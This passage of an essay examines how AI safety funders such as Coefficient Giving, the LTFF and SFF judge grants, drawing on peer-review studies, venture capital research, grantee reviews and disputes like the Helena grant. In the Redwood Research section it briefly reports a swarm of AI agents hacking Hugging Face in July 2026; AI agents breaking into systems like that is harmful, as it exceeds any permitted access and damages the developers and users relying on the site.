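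Both analyses can be right. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 44 citations. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely grants differed, was 574. A difference of 44 citations per grant matters to an agency that makes thousands of grants, but it is small compared with the variation between grants. Similarly, even if a skilled AI safety grantmaker's choices were 15% better on average, nobody could tell from a few dozen results.

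Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the best fifth of applications and that the NIH then choose among those by lottery or according to its own priorities. They found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned clearly more citations than the rest. A lottery across the whole top fifth would discard that information, so their results better fit a mix of jury picks and lots like the Volkswagen Foundation's.

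Much also depends on how a funder combines its reviewers' opinions. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue that science agencies are cautious partly because they take a simple average of reviewers' scores. New ideas tend to divide reviewers, so they rarely get consistently high scores. The LTFF also averages votes, which puts new ideas at the same disadvantage.

### Whether AI safety researchers agree

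*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a small test within AI safety. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Agreement was no better afterwards, at 49% overall. It was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence, but this happened in fewer than one in five comparisons. For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals to which a confident researcher had given clearly different scores. They estimated that other researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time.

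Some of the disagreement was easy to fix. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reader could catch many such mistakes in minutes. Other disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of making progress differently.

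This should worry a funder that lets one or two people decide, because an applicant's success may depend heavily on who reads the application. The problem is probably less severe for real grants than for these proposals. The researchers had only about six minutes per proposal, and they couldn't interview anyone or check a track record. The proposals also came from the same AI system, which had already filtered out its weaker ideas, so they may have been unusually hard to tell apart.

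Agreement among researchers also doesn't show that their judgments are accurate, because nobody carried out the projects to see which proposal in each pair was better. The researchers may agree because they share fashionable opinions. Karnofsky's ideal grant might do badly in such a test, since he was looking for important ideas that few people yet appreciated.

Funders can't yet avoid the problem by having an AI model choose. The best model in the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance.

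### Why successful investors keep succeeding

Karnofsky's comparison with venture capital suggests another way to test the policy, because investors make many risky bets and can see how they turn out. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018) cites figures from 246 investments in the United States and Canada. The most common outcome was a write-off, in which investors lost nearly everything. American investments returned an average of more than 400% when the company later went public and 143% when another business bought it.

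One average IPO therefore paid for about four write-offs of the same size. That supports Karnofsky's claim that a portfolio can do well even if many of its bets fail, although his example needed one success to cover nine failures. It doesn't show that an investor who accepts more failures will earn more, because bad investors also have many failures.

Nanda and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some venture capital firms keep doing well. The obvious explanation is that they are better at picking companies or helping them grow. According to IESE Insight, a publication of Samila's business school, the economists analysed 46,013 investments from between 1961 and 2008. They tracked the results until 2016, so that even the latest companies had eight years to succeed.

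Early success did predict later success. Each additional IPO among a firm's first ten investments raised the expected IPO rate on its later ones by about 1.6 percentage points, a relative increase of 8% over the overall rate of about 20%. But about half of this advantage came from investing in the right industries and places at the right time. Among firms that invested in the same industry, state, year and stage of a company's growth, the advantage fell to about 4%. By a firm's sixtieth investment, little or none of the advantage remained.

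To test for skill, the economists replaced a firm's own early results with those of other investors who had backed similar companies in the same places and years. A firm's talent for choosing or advising particular companies should not affect those investors' results. Yet their success predicted the firm's later success as strongly as its own early results did. Firms with early wins were also no better than others at choosing promising industries and regions when they moved into new ones.

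Early success did bring access to better deals. Successful firms joined larger groups of investors and moved towards later funding rounds, when it is easier to see which companies are promising. Founders also like prestigious investors and sometimes accept a lower price to get them. A firm that was lucky at first could therefore earn better returns later without being better at choosing companies.

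This bears on Berger's remark that the early AI safety bets look prescient. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety well before AI became a major industry, and the field's later growth would have made many early grants look wise, including some careless ones. Choosing AI safety that early may well have been good judgement. But venture firms that had picked a booming industry were no better than others at picking the next one, so success with one cause is weak evidence about a funder's other choices. A fairer test of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers would compare their early grants with those of other AI safety donors in the same years, though there were few such donors.

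Being well known can also make a funder look more skilled than it is. Promising researchers approach it first, and its grants help them attract staff and further money. Coefficient's grantees might therefore do better than other researchers even if its staff chose at random from the strongest applicants.

Venture capital also gives some support to strict renewals. Many investors believe that the best firms are distinguished by their willingness to stop funding disappointing companies, and Nanda and colleagues cite research showing that highly regarded firms renewed their investments less often than others. An investor can take a chance on an unproven company and still refuse it a second investment. For an AI safety funder, the equivalent would be to accept long shots at the first grant and demand much better reasons at the renewal, when there is more evidence to judge.

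### Where the comparison with investors breaks down

A venture capital firm's investors can see its returns, and firms with poor early results probably have trouble raising another fund. An AI safety funder has no such returns to show. Even if its poor choices came to light, it would not automatically lose money, because its donors can continue to believe in it. Coefficient also has few rivals large enough to replace it.

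Beating rivals to the best projects can also be worth less to a foundation than to an investor. An investor who beats a rival to an excellent company earns the profit, even if the company would have done just as well with the rival's money. A foundation that beats another donor to an excellent project may achieve very little, because its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. Access to the best applicants can therefore make a foundation's record look impressive while adding little good, since those applicants are the most likely to find money elsewhere. This matters less in AI safety than in a crowded field, because an applicant whom Coefficient rejects may have few other sources of funding.

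The most important difference is in the possible losses. A venture investor who puts $1 million into a company can lose $1 million and usually no more, while the possible gain has no fixed limit. This makes wild bets attractive, because a wild bet that fails loses no more than an ordinary one. A failed start-up hurts its investors and employees but seldom does much harm to the public.

A grant can do harm beyond wasting money. It might help to build more dangerous AI, or persuade a government to adopt a bad law. If it causes harm by achieving its stated goals, the funder may count it as a success and pay for more. Investors who tolerate failure are mostly tolerating bets that return nothing. Their example gives an AI safety funder a reason to accept a 90% chance of achieving nothing, but not even a modest chance of making a catastrophe more likely.

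## Can an AI safety funder tell success from failure?

A grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing is worth making only if it really has a 10% chance of success, and a funder can check that only against its own record. Suppose that 10% of a good funder's grants become hits, compared with 5% of a poor funder's. The chance of getting no hits in twenty grants is 12% for the good funder (0.9²⁰) and 36% for the poor one (0.95²⁰). Someone who initially thought a funder equally likely to be good or poor should, after twenty grants without a hit, put the chance that it is poor at about 75%, which is a reason for suspicion but a weak reason to replace the staff.

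It takes about 150 grants to reliably tell a good funder with a 10% hit rate from a poor one with a 5% hit rate. Over that many grants, the good funder should average fifteen hits and the poor one seven or eight. A test could then correctly identify the good funder 80% of the time, while mistaking the poor one for good only 5% of the time. If hits were rarer, the same test would need far more grants, about 800 for rates of 2% and 1%.

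Coefficient Giving makes enough grants for the easier task of judging its grants as a group. It says its technical AI safety team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. But the team had asked for proposals on a list of priority research directions, and grants in the same direction may succeed or fail together, so the funder can learn less from them than it would from the same number of unrelated grants.

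The test works only if the funder decides what counts as a hit before looking at the results. Otherwise, it can turn a 5% hit rate into 10% by including some grants that went fairly well. Counting hits also ignores their size, and one enormous success could be worth more than ten ordinary ones.

Judges may also be kinder to a funder they admire. Wildeford planned to guard against this in his abandoned study of large foundations. By March 2017 he intended to compare five foreign aid funders that took big risks with five that preferred proven methods, using four large grants from each. He and a collaborator would have ranked all 40 grants without knowing who had made them, and they expected the project to take about 70 hours. The study ended for lack of public grant records. That is less of a problem in AI safety, where Coefficient, SFF and the LTFF all publish lists of grants. However, Wildeford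 planned to choose from each funder's ten largest grants, and a similar study of Coefficient would miss successes that started small.

### What happened to 23 small grants

One outsider, Nuño Sempere, has tried to count successes and failures at the LTFF, which funded AI safety along with other work on the long-term future. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, published in 2021, looked at grants from November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and mostly did not contact people, aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

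| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. It could also mean the fund took too little risk, since Karnofsky was willing to make grants with a 90% chance of failure.

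The table can't settle this because it doesn't show which grants were hits. A modest project can exceed expectations without doing much good, and one grant in the top row could have done more good than the other 22 combined. For example, Sempere's top row includes a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. But Sempere acknowledged that the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, and he couldn't measure that. Miles also had income from his viewers, so the grant was only partly responsible for the results.

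The largest share of the money went to grantees Sempere could find very little about. At first he was inclined to treat this as a sign of failure, but he followed up on some of them and learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The fund could have filled many of these gaps by asking its grantees. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a review like his.

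He also wrote a private version that assessed the grants one by one, and shared it with some of the fund's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He kept it private because most grantees had probably taken sensible risks, and a bad review could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. This is a good reason to protect individuals, but a weaker one for organisations with multimillion-dollar budgets. Some funders do discuss their disappointments in public. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* covers grants the platform considered great and others it thought were a poor fit.

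Sempere had a conflict of interest of his own. Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists a $41,337 grant to him for a year of research, some of it with Ozzie Gooen, who later suggested the review. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts, and his results were not especially favourable to the fund. Still, he was judging a fund that had recently paid him and might do so again.

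### Forecasts the funder scored itself

Open Philanthropy has much more data on its own predictions. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that its staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had marked 743 as true or false and 115 as not assessed. The other 487 were overdue for scoring.

Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. A forecaster would score about the same by giving every event a chance of either 68% or 32%, if the events in each group happened at exactly those rates.

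The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events mostly happened about as often as they had predicted. Only slightly more than half of the events they gave more than a 90% chance happened, but there were just eight such predictions. They were worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Muehlhauser explained that people can become well calibrated by recognising the limits of their knowledge, but need to do research to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Grantmakers made most of their predictions in seconds or minutes.

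Predictions with a low stated probability are the most like a bet on a hit. Events that staff gave a chance of 10% or less came true 12% of the time, about twice as often as they had predicted. Some of these events may have been bad news, because Open Philanthropy's form invited staff to predict what they worried about as well as what they hoped for, so the result may not mean that long shots succeed more often than staff expect.

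About half of the predictions covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. Prieto's examples include whether a grantee would hire staff, whether a trusted expert would think its work "very good" after two years, and whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, which the funder partly controls. The overall score also combines AI safety with other causes, such as vaccines and hen welfare. It is therefore evidence that grantmakers had a reasonable idea of what their grantees would do next, but very little evidence of whether the AI grants reduced the risk of catastrophe.

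The grantmaker who made a prediction usually scored it as well. Prieto acknowledged that people might choose easy events to predict or interpret unclear results in their own favour, perhaps without realising it. A colleague could check for this with little effort by scoring a random sample. Even so, Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing a mediocre score and explaining its weaknesses. GiveWell, whose grants are much easier to measure, later reviewed 198 of its forecasts and concluded that it still had a lot of work to do.

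### MATS

In his letter for 2025, Berger lists Coefficient's biggest wins. He credits its global health grants with saving over 100,000 lives and its farm animal work with improving the lives of more than 3 billion animals. For AI safety, he writes that Coefficient "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who went on to do important work, but he gives no comparable number. The closest figure in the letter is that over 80% of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

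That figure describes what alumni did after the programme, some of which they would have done anyway. Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that a job placement adds to the field only if the person would not otherwise have got a safety job and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Suppose 80 of a programme's alumni take safety jobs. If 60 of them would have found such jobs anyway, that leaves 20. If employers would have filled half of those 20 posts with equally good people, the programme has added ten people to the field.

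The published surveys can't show where MATS falls between ten and 80. In 2024, MATS reported survey answers from 72 alumni, 46% of those from its first four programmes. Of the respondents, 78% were working on AI alignment, including 29% who were working independently. The share among all alumni of those programmes would be 36% if none of the people who didn't respond worked in the field, and 90% if all of them did. According to an analysis of a 2025 survey by MATS, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the answers should be treated as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

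In the 2024 survey, again 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, which combined these two very different answers. About 30% would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023. Thomas-Walters thinks people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

She audited 17 training programmes in AI safety and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. She too favours comparing applicants just above and below the cut-off, using scores the programmes already hold. Each programme is small, so several would probably have to pool their data.

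Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks the right comparison is with a junior researcher who moves to a research hub and hopes a mentor answers their emails. In his reply to Thomas-Walters, he said MATS mainly aimed to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if they would have got there eventually. In the 2024 survey, 24% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, speed could matter a lot. But a funder can measure speed too, by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first safety job.

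Kidd also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who said that the safety organisation Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. If he is right, MATS's contribution to Apollo may be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements, and a study of borderline applicants would probably miss it. Someone who had worked with another training programme, ML4Good, objected similarly that they expected the best three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. A funder would learn from her study whether to pay for a bigger cohort, but she accepted that it might not show whether the programme should exist.

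Even a perfect study of MATS would not show what Open Philanthropy's first $250,000 achieved. The LTFF already existed and SFF started the same year, so the students might have raised the money elsewhere, but there were few such donors and $250,000 was a large sum for a side project. Later grants also contributed to the programme's growth. Leaving aside whether the alumni who joined AI companies have made AI safer, MATS was probably a good bet, but nobody has published the evidence needed to judge how good it was.

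### Redwood Research

Coefficient's other prominent example is Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that it helped start and still funds. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Smith reported that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach.

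This is better evidence than a funder's praise, because OpenAI needed competent help and presumably had other groups to choose from. It suggests the money helped build an organisation with rare and useful skills. It doesn't show how much Redwood's analysis reduced the risk of another breach, or whether a different group could have done the work equally well.

Smith asked whether organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropic funding, and Berger said that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist". That seems plausible, since much of this research offers little profit. But SFF or Longview might have paid for some of Redwood's work if Coefficient had not. A funder could investigate this by asking other donors what they would have given, ideally before announcing its own grant.

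### Wins too sensitive to publish

The public examples may not be the best ones. Julian Hazell, who joined Coefficient Giving as an AI governance grantmaker in August 2023, wrote after leaving in 2026 that many of the most impressive wins he knew about were too sensitive to describe. He admitted that he was asking readers to take his word for it, and suggested that anyone considering a career in grantmaking ask the grantmakers they spoke to for more evidence.

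Some secrecy is reasonable, because a group that advises a government may lose its influence if its funder boasts about the advice. But secret wins make the funder's record much harder to judge. Suppose a funder has made 150 grants and can point to five public hits, a worse rate than that of the poor funder in the earlier example. If it says it has ten more hits it can't discuss, it looks as successful as the good funder. The funder may also have secret failures, which its staff have less reason to mention.

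Outsiders can check secret grants without making them public. The Long-Term Future Fund granted up to $40,000 to a PhD student who wanted to remain anonymous, in the same round as its grant to Sempere. The managers recognised that the anonymity made it harder for donors to hold them to account, so they asked Rohin Shah, a safety researcher with no connection to the fund, to review the grant. Shah thought it was clearly good enough to fund, though he saw a small risk that the student would leave safety work after graduating.

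Coefficient could do the same with its confidential successes, if the reviewer also saw a random sample of its other confidential grants, not just the ones the staff were proud of. Some of the material already exists. In his reply to Thomas-Walters, Kidd said that Coefficient had investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the investigations. He expected that it had done the same for other large grantees. If so, Coefficient may know much more about its results than outsiders do, and its lack of accountability is partly a choice.

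### How Open Philanthropy left criminal justice reform

Open Philanthropy has given up a large programme at least once. From 2013 to 2021 it spent about $200 million on criminal justice reform in the United States, mainly to reduce the number of people in prison. In 2015 it hired Chloe Cockburn to run the programme and described the decision largely as a bet on her. In 2021 it turned the programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, and gave it $50 million. Five other donors committed another $39 million, according to the news report *With More Donors on Board* (2021).

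Sempere (2022) argued in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* that Open Philanthropy should have acted sooner. He guessed that spending between $2 billion and $20 billion would have a 1% to 10% chance of achieving major reform. By that estimate, each additional year of healthy life would cost about $8,160, compared with $245 through the Against Malaria Foundation and $690 through GiveDirectly.

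Sempere originally estimated an average cost of $76,000 per healthy year. Readers pointed out that he had averaged this ratio across thousands of simulations, which let a few very bad outcomes dominate the result. He should have divided the average cost by the average benefit. The same correction lowered his estimate for closing New York's notoriously bad Rikers jail from about $5,000 to $837, not far from GiveDirectly's figure. His model also left out the money saved by holding fewer prisoners and any effect on crime. The model casts some doubt on the hope of sweeping national reform, but much less on the programme's best grants.

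Sempere's stronger evidence was Open Philanthropy's own reasoning. In 2019 the funder said that GiveWell's top charities were becoming harder to beat, and it tentatively made its standard for new programmes ten times stricter. Cockburn said in 2020 that the funder estimated her criminal justice programme to be about a quarter as valuable as those charities, although she believed the true figure was higher. By Sempere's count, Open Philanthropy committed another $100 million to criminal justice after the 2019 announcement.

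Open Philanthropy replied that its spending had not jumped in 2019. Its website recorded multi-year grants in full in the year they were awarded, and the programme's budget had stayed at about $25 million a year since 2017. It said it had left the field slowly, and accepted that this meant making some grants below its usual standard, because a sudden exit would make future grantees afraid to expand and good staff reluctant to join. It had also learned lessons about funding advocacy that it expected to use elsewhere. If the episode led Sempere to trust its decisions less, the funder thought that was good.

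This convincingly answers the suspicion that Open Philanthropy had rushed money out in 2019. Its reasons for a gradual exit are sensible, but they don't show that the exit had to cost so much. Sempere doubted that Open Philanthropy would have agreed in advance to spend $100 million on leaving.

Its forecasting system didn't prevent the delay either. Staff mostly made predictions about individual grants, not about whether the whole programme was a mistake. Sempere suggested offering prizes to critics who changed the funder's mind, and inviting trusted advisers to bet on whether the funder would later regret a grant or a new programme. An AI safety funder could use both ideas without measuring the risk of catastrophe. But the bets would reward advisers for predicting the funder's future opinion, which could still be wrong.

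Open Philanthropy left criminal justice because it could compare a year in prison with a death from malaria, at least roughly, and the malaria charities looked better. The decision was not based on a finding that its criminal justice grants had failed, and when Open Philanthropy announced the change, it still called the cause important and underfunded.

Open Philanthropy has not applied that test to AI safety. It kept work on the far future out of the comparison under its policy of worldview diversification, which divides money between causes that rest on different values instead of ranking them all on one scale. This avoids a comparison that would depend mostly on guesses, but it also means that better opportunities in global health, which led the funder to leave criminal justice, would not lead it to leave AI safety.

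## How closely are AI safety grants investigated?

When results take years, a funder's main protection against a bad grant is to investigate it before approving it. Karnofsky accepted that a good hits-based grant might look careless from outside, but he expected the staff behind it to have studied the idea closely. Critics doubt that AI safety funders study ideas this closely, partly because so few people are available to do it.

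### How many grants each person handles

In March 2026 Hazell, the former Coefficient grantmaker, guessed that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. These staff directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026, or roughly $17 million to $33 million per full-time position. In May, Coefficient told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct more than $100 million.

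The number of grants per investigator is a better guide to how closely grants are investigated than the amount of money per investigator, because a $20 million grant doesn't take a hundred times as long to investigate as a $200,000 one. According to Berger's letter for Coefficient Giving, its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Late that year the team had only three grant investigators, according to *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025), which one of them wrote. That is about 67 grants each, or more than one a week.

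Mendel spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by writing calls for applications and pitching research ideas to scientists. If the three investigators each had half of an 1,800-hour year for their other work, they had about 13 hours per grant, including time spent on applications they rejected. The true figure could be higher, because generalist colleagues handled parts of the larger investigations, such as checking whether an organisation had a healthy board. It could also be lower, because the team had tripled in size over the previous year and was probably smaller for part of 2025. Thirteen hours seems adequate for renewing a grant to a well-known researcher, but short for investigating a new organisation that wants several million dollars.

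Berger wrote that the technical team had changed its approval process to move faster, and that other teams were considering something similar. He didn't describe the change, but it may have been an early version of the wider overhaul in spring 2026, after which most grants needed only one approval besides the investigator's. Coefficient Giving says it also cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its standard. But it expected the full process for a 2026 biosecurity call to take one to two months.

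The amounts have kept growing. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger was proud that his organisation made unusually many grants per staff member for a foundation of its size, but a critic could cite this as evidence that it investigates grants too little.

The second person's approval is also a weaker check than it may sound, because the approver is mostly judging a case made by the grant's advocate. Hazell explained that grantmakers have to argue for good grants internally, since a grant can look obviously good to someone who has spent months on a subject but not at all obvious to the senior people who approve it.

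This matters more when the grantmaker helped to design the project. The researcher Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing time. Mendel spoke to him a few times, encouraged him to plan something more ambitious, and eventually gave him and a colleague $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should, and they say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. This is a good example of what an energetic grantmaker can do, and Mendel knew the project much better than someone who had only read an application. But a grantmaker who has persuaded an applicant to make a plan a hundred times larger is badly placed to judge whether it is too large.

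### The cost of investigating more

Having too few staff can also leave good projects unfunded. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or wait longer than they should have, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient closed its open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff to create new projects. One of its managers said some strong grantees had funding gaps because they were waiting in a queue, or because staff couldn't re-examine every group's needs every few months.

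These delays are the best argument for shorter investigations. Suppose a grantmaker has 900 hours and can study either 45 grants for 20 hours each or 90 grants for 10 hours each. If the hurried grants are worth 20% less on average, the grantmaker still does 60% more good by studying 90. This argument holds only if there are 90 promising proposals and enough money to fund them, which seems likely from Hazell's account. It also assumes that the extra mistakes only waste money. If the grantmaker hurries and funds even one seriously harmful project, the damage could outweigh the gain from all the others.

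A forum commenter who sometimes recommends grants for SFF was puzzled by Coefficient's staff shortage. SFF hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. The commenter asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if this works, and whether SFF should stop if it doesn't. The Coefficient manager replied that private information made him doubt some of SFF's choices, and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have made them. He added that much of his own team's work went into finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than answering applications. That explains why Coefficient needs more staff, but it doesn't explain as well why it can't hire temporary help to review established grantees.

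Coefficient has tried to hire more permanent staff instead. When it offered Mendel his job, it had no other candidate left. It has been reluctant to lower its standards much because it fears lasting damage from weaker hires.

Knowledge can partly make up for a lack of time. A colleague of Mendel's said that Mendel could evaluate proposals in his specialities faster and better than the colleague could, and that without him the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in those areas. One commenter on Mendel's post thought that most Coefficient grantmakers still lacked a deep understanding of the hardest technical problems in AI safety. Green-Lowe looked through the public profiles of AI safety grantmakers at five funders and found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a foundation outside effective altruism. He thought this left them ignorant of ordinary methods for comparing applications,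 which was one of his reasons for wanting rubrics.

### The Center for AI Policy

Funders seldom publish their refusals, but Green-Lowe published the ones his group, the Center for AI Policy, had received. The group wanted money to continue its work in Washington, where it developed policy proposals, met congressional staff and lobbied for AI safety laws. Green-Lowe put the cost at about $2 million.

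Open Philanthropy sent the fullest reply. It held the center's policy thinking "in high regard" but doubted its "political aptitudes". It said the center's lobbying record was better than staff had first thought, but still not strong enough. The center was a type of American nonprofit that is allowed to lobby heavily but whose donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes. Open Philanthropy held such groups to an especially high standard because money for them was scarce. It also did not think its grant would make enough of a difference.

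Green-Lowe could not tell from the letter how high the standard was or what would have met it. The letter contained no figures or scores, and did not explain what political aptitude meant or how staff had judged it. He also found no discussion of three of Open Philanthropy's six published considerations: the center's strategic judgement, its handling of risks, and the size of its request.

Longview's reply was vaguer. It said the center's work was good and that it might recommend the group later, but that it knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. It did not say what made the others more promising.

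The LTFF sent a standard rejection in March 2024, explaining that it had too many applications to give feedback. When Green-Lowe pressed its managers, he got three very different answers. The first manager, who had worked at the center until the month before, thought political advocacy was generally unpromising and that the center wasn't getting the results he wanted. He repeatedly offered to write up his objections but never did. The second said he didn't know enough about the center to have a strong view. The third worried that the center was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone, and that it would trade honesty for influence. Green-Lowe sent him three recent articles in which the center plainly stated the larger danger, and says he got no direct response.

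The funders may have investigated the center closely even though their letters were brief. Open Philanthropy had been collecting information from the center for months and raised its opinion of the lobbying record during that time, which suggests that somebody examined the evidence. Longview compared the center with several other groups it had investigated. The LTFF had a manager with inside knowledge of the center, although Green-Lowe doesn't say whether that manager took part in the decision. Green-Lowe sent his account to the five largest institutional funders a week before he published it. Several people corrected details, but he thinks nobody disproved his main claim that the funders judged most AI governance applications informally.

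The funders may also have been right about the center. Open Philanthropy and one LTFF manager both doubted its results, and some SFF recommenders thought other organisations had done more to change policy. But SFF had supported it in 2024, and both Open Philanthropy and Longview praised parts of its work. The clearest sign that funders investigated little is that one SFF recommender admitted to having no inside knowledge of Washington and "mainly deferring to what DC people told me." It is sensible to ask people with more experience, but if several funders ask the same few people, a group can receive four or five refusals that are all based on one opinion, and it will never learn what that opinion was.

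Other applicants had similar experiences. Apart Research, an AI safety group, said it had been "somewhat unlucky" with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed the chance to answer the funder's doubts. Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with over 15 years in public advocacy, negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks about an AI safety communications project. Open Philanthropy also refused him without a detailed explanation.

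These complaints all come from people who wanted more money, so they are weak evidence that the decisions were wrong. But they point to a mistake that funders could easily avoid. If an investigator's main objection is factual, such as the LTFF manager's belief that the center was hiding its real concerns, the applicant may be able to correct it. A funder could send serious applicants its two or three main doubts before it decides. This would take much less work than a public explanation, and the replies would probably improve some decisions.

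### The Helena grant

A revealing argument about whether hits-based giving excuses thin investigation concerns a biosecurity grant. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to Helena, an organisation that had worked on many unrelated issues. Open Philanthropy's *Helena Health Security Policy* said only that the money would support work on health security policy, which fell within the funder's biosecurity programme.

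In the forum post *Questions about OP grant to Helena*, a writer who worked in global health asked how Open Philanthropy had justified its grant to Helena. The writer could find no record of Helena working on health security policy, saw the organisation as a product of its founder's family wealth, and cited press reports that people it had named as affiliates denied working with it. The writer also asked why Helena was the best choice when other American groups had long experience in the subject, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had once turned them down for a job.

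The head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, who had investigated the grant himself, replied in the comments that someone had introduced him to Helena that September. He had made reference calls to check its claims about its impact, considered concerns like the writer's, and decided there was enough of a case for a "hits-based bet", especially since Open Philanthropy's standards were looser at the time. He said he had no conflict of interest and that his only contact with Helena had been three phone calls and some emails.

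One reader called this reply "very close to content-free" because it amounted to saying that he had done his checks. Others found the description of those checks useful. Both have a point, because the reference calls show that someone investigated but not what Helena might achieve.

Some readers defended the grant on the grounds that a small chance of a large payoff could justify it. One argued that anyone who called it obviously bad must be at least 90% sure that it would not bring in $5 million for work on catastrophic risks, since a 10% chance of $5 million would cover the cost. The commenter withdrew this argument after someone pointed out that critics might object on principle. The argument would also justify almost any $500,000 grant, because a defender could imagine a $5 million benefit from it. The investigator needs some reason to believe that the chance is 10% and not 0.1%.

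Another commenter argued, more convincingly, that long odds can excuse a grantee's lack of experience, but a hits-based funder still needs specific reasons to expect a large success from this group rather than another in the same field. Long odds also don't rebut an allegation that a grantee has misrepresented itself. As an easy remedy, a third commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy say what the hit would be and why Helena was well placed to achieve it.

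Open Philanthropy could have had good reasons for its silence. One reader guessed that it hoped to draw a wealthy family's other giving towards biosecurity, a plan that would probably fail if the funder announced it. The same reader proposed letting a few trusted people see the reasoning behind challenged grants under a confidentiality agreement. They would rate from 1 to 7 how reasonable the decision was and how appropriate the secrecy was, and publish only a combined score. This process would be too cumbersome for most grants, but six-figure grants that look this odd from outside are presumably rare.

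Other readers thought the critics expected too much, since Open Philanthropy had never promised to justify each grant in public and most large foundations would probably ignore such a question. But one person privately told a commenter that they didn't feel comfortable criticising Open Philanthropy in public, so there may have been more discontent than the thread showed.

About six months later, a commenter wrote that Helena's recent work "basically fully justifies the grant", adding that success strongly supports a hits-based bet while failure is only weak evidence against it. This holds only if the success would be rare without good judgement. For example, if a careful grantmaker's long shots succeed 10% of the time and a careless one's 1% of the time, a success multiplies the odds that the grantmaker was careful by ten, while a failure lowers those odds by only about 9%. Open Philanthropy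 had not said publicly what would count as such a success.

Helena went on to bring together senior people from government, industry and universities at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center to discuss biological threats, mainly those related to AI, and the meeting led to a published statement. In January 2026, Helena and the research organisation RAND ran a workshop for 22 participants, and RAND published the results as *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026). These events are evidence that Helena could attract serious partners, which the original critic had doubted. Calling the grant a hit still seems premature, because the events don't show that Helena changed any policy.

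### What Open Philanthropy stopped publishing

In early 2016, Open Philanthropy still explained most of its grants in depth, so it would probably have published a detailed case for a grant like Helena's. Karnofsky also gave an administrative reason for ending this practice. Grantmakers had previously written one document both to recommend a grant internally and to explain it to the public. Once other staff began writing separate public versions, these became extra work and no longer helped the organisation keep track of its own thinking. He still planned to write in detail about many grants, and expected to share much more than other funders did.

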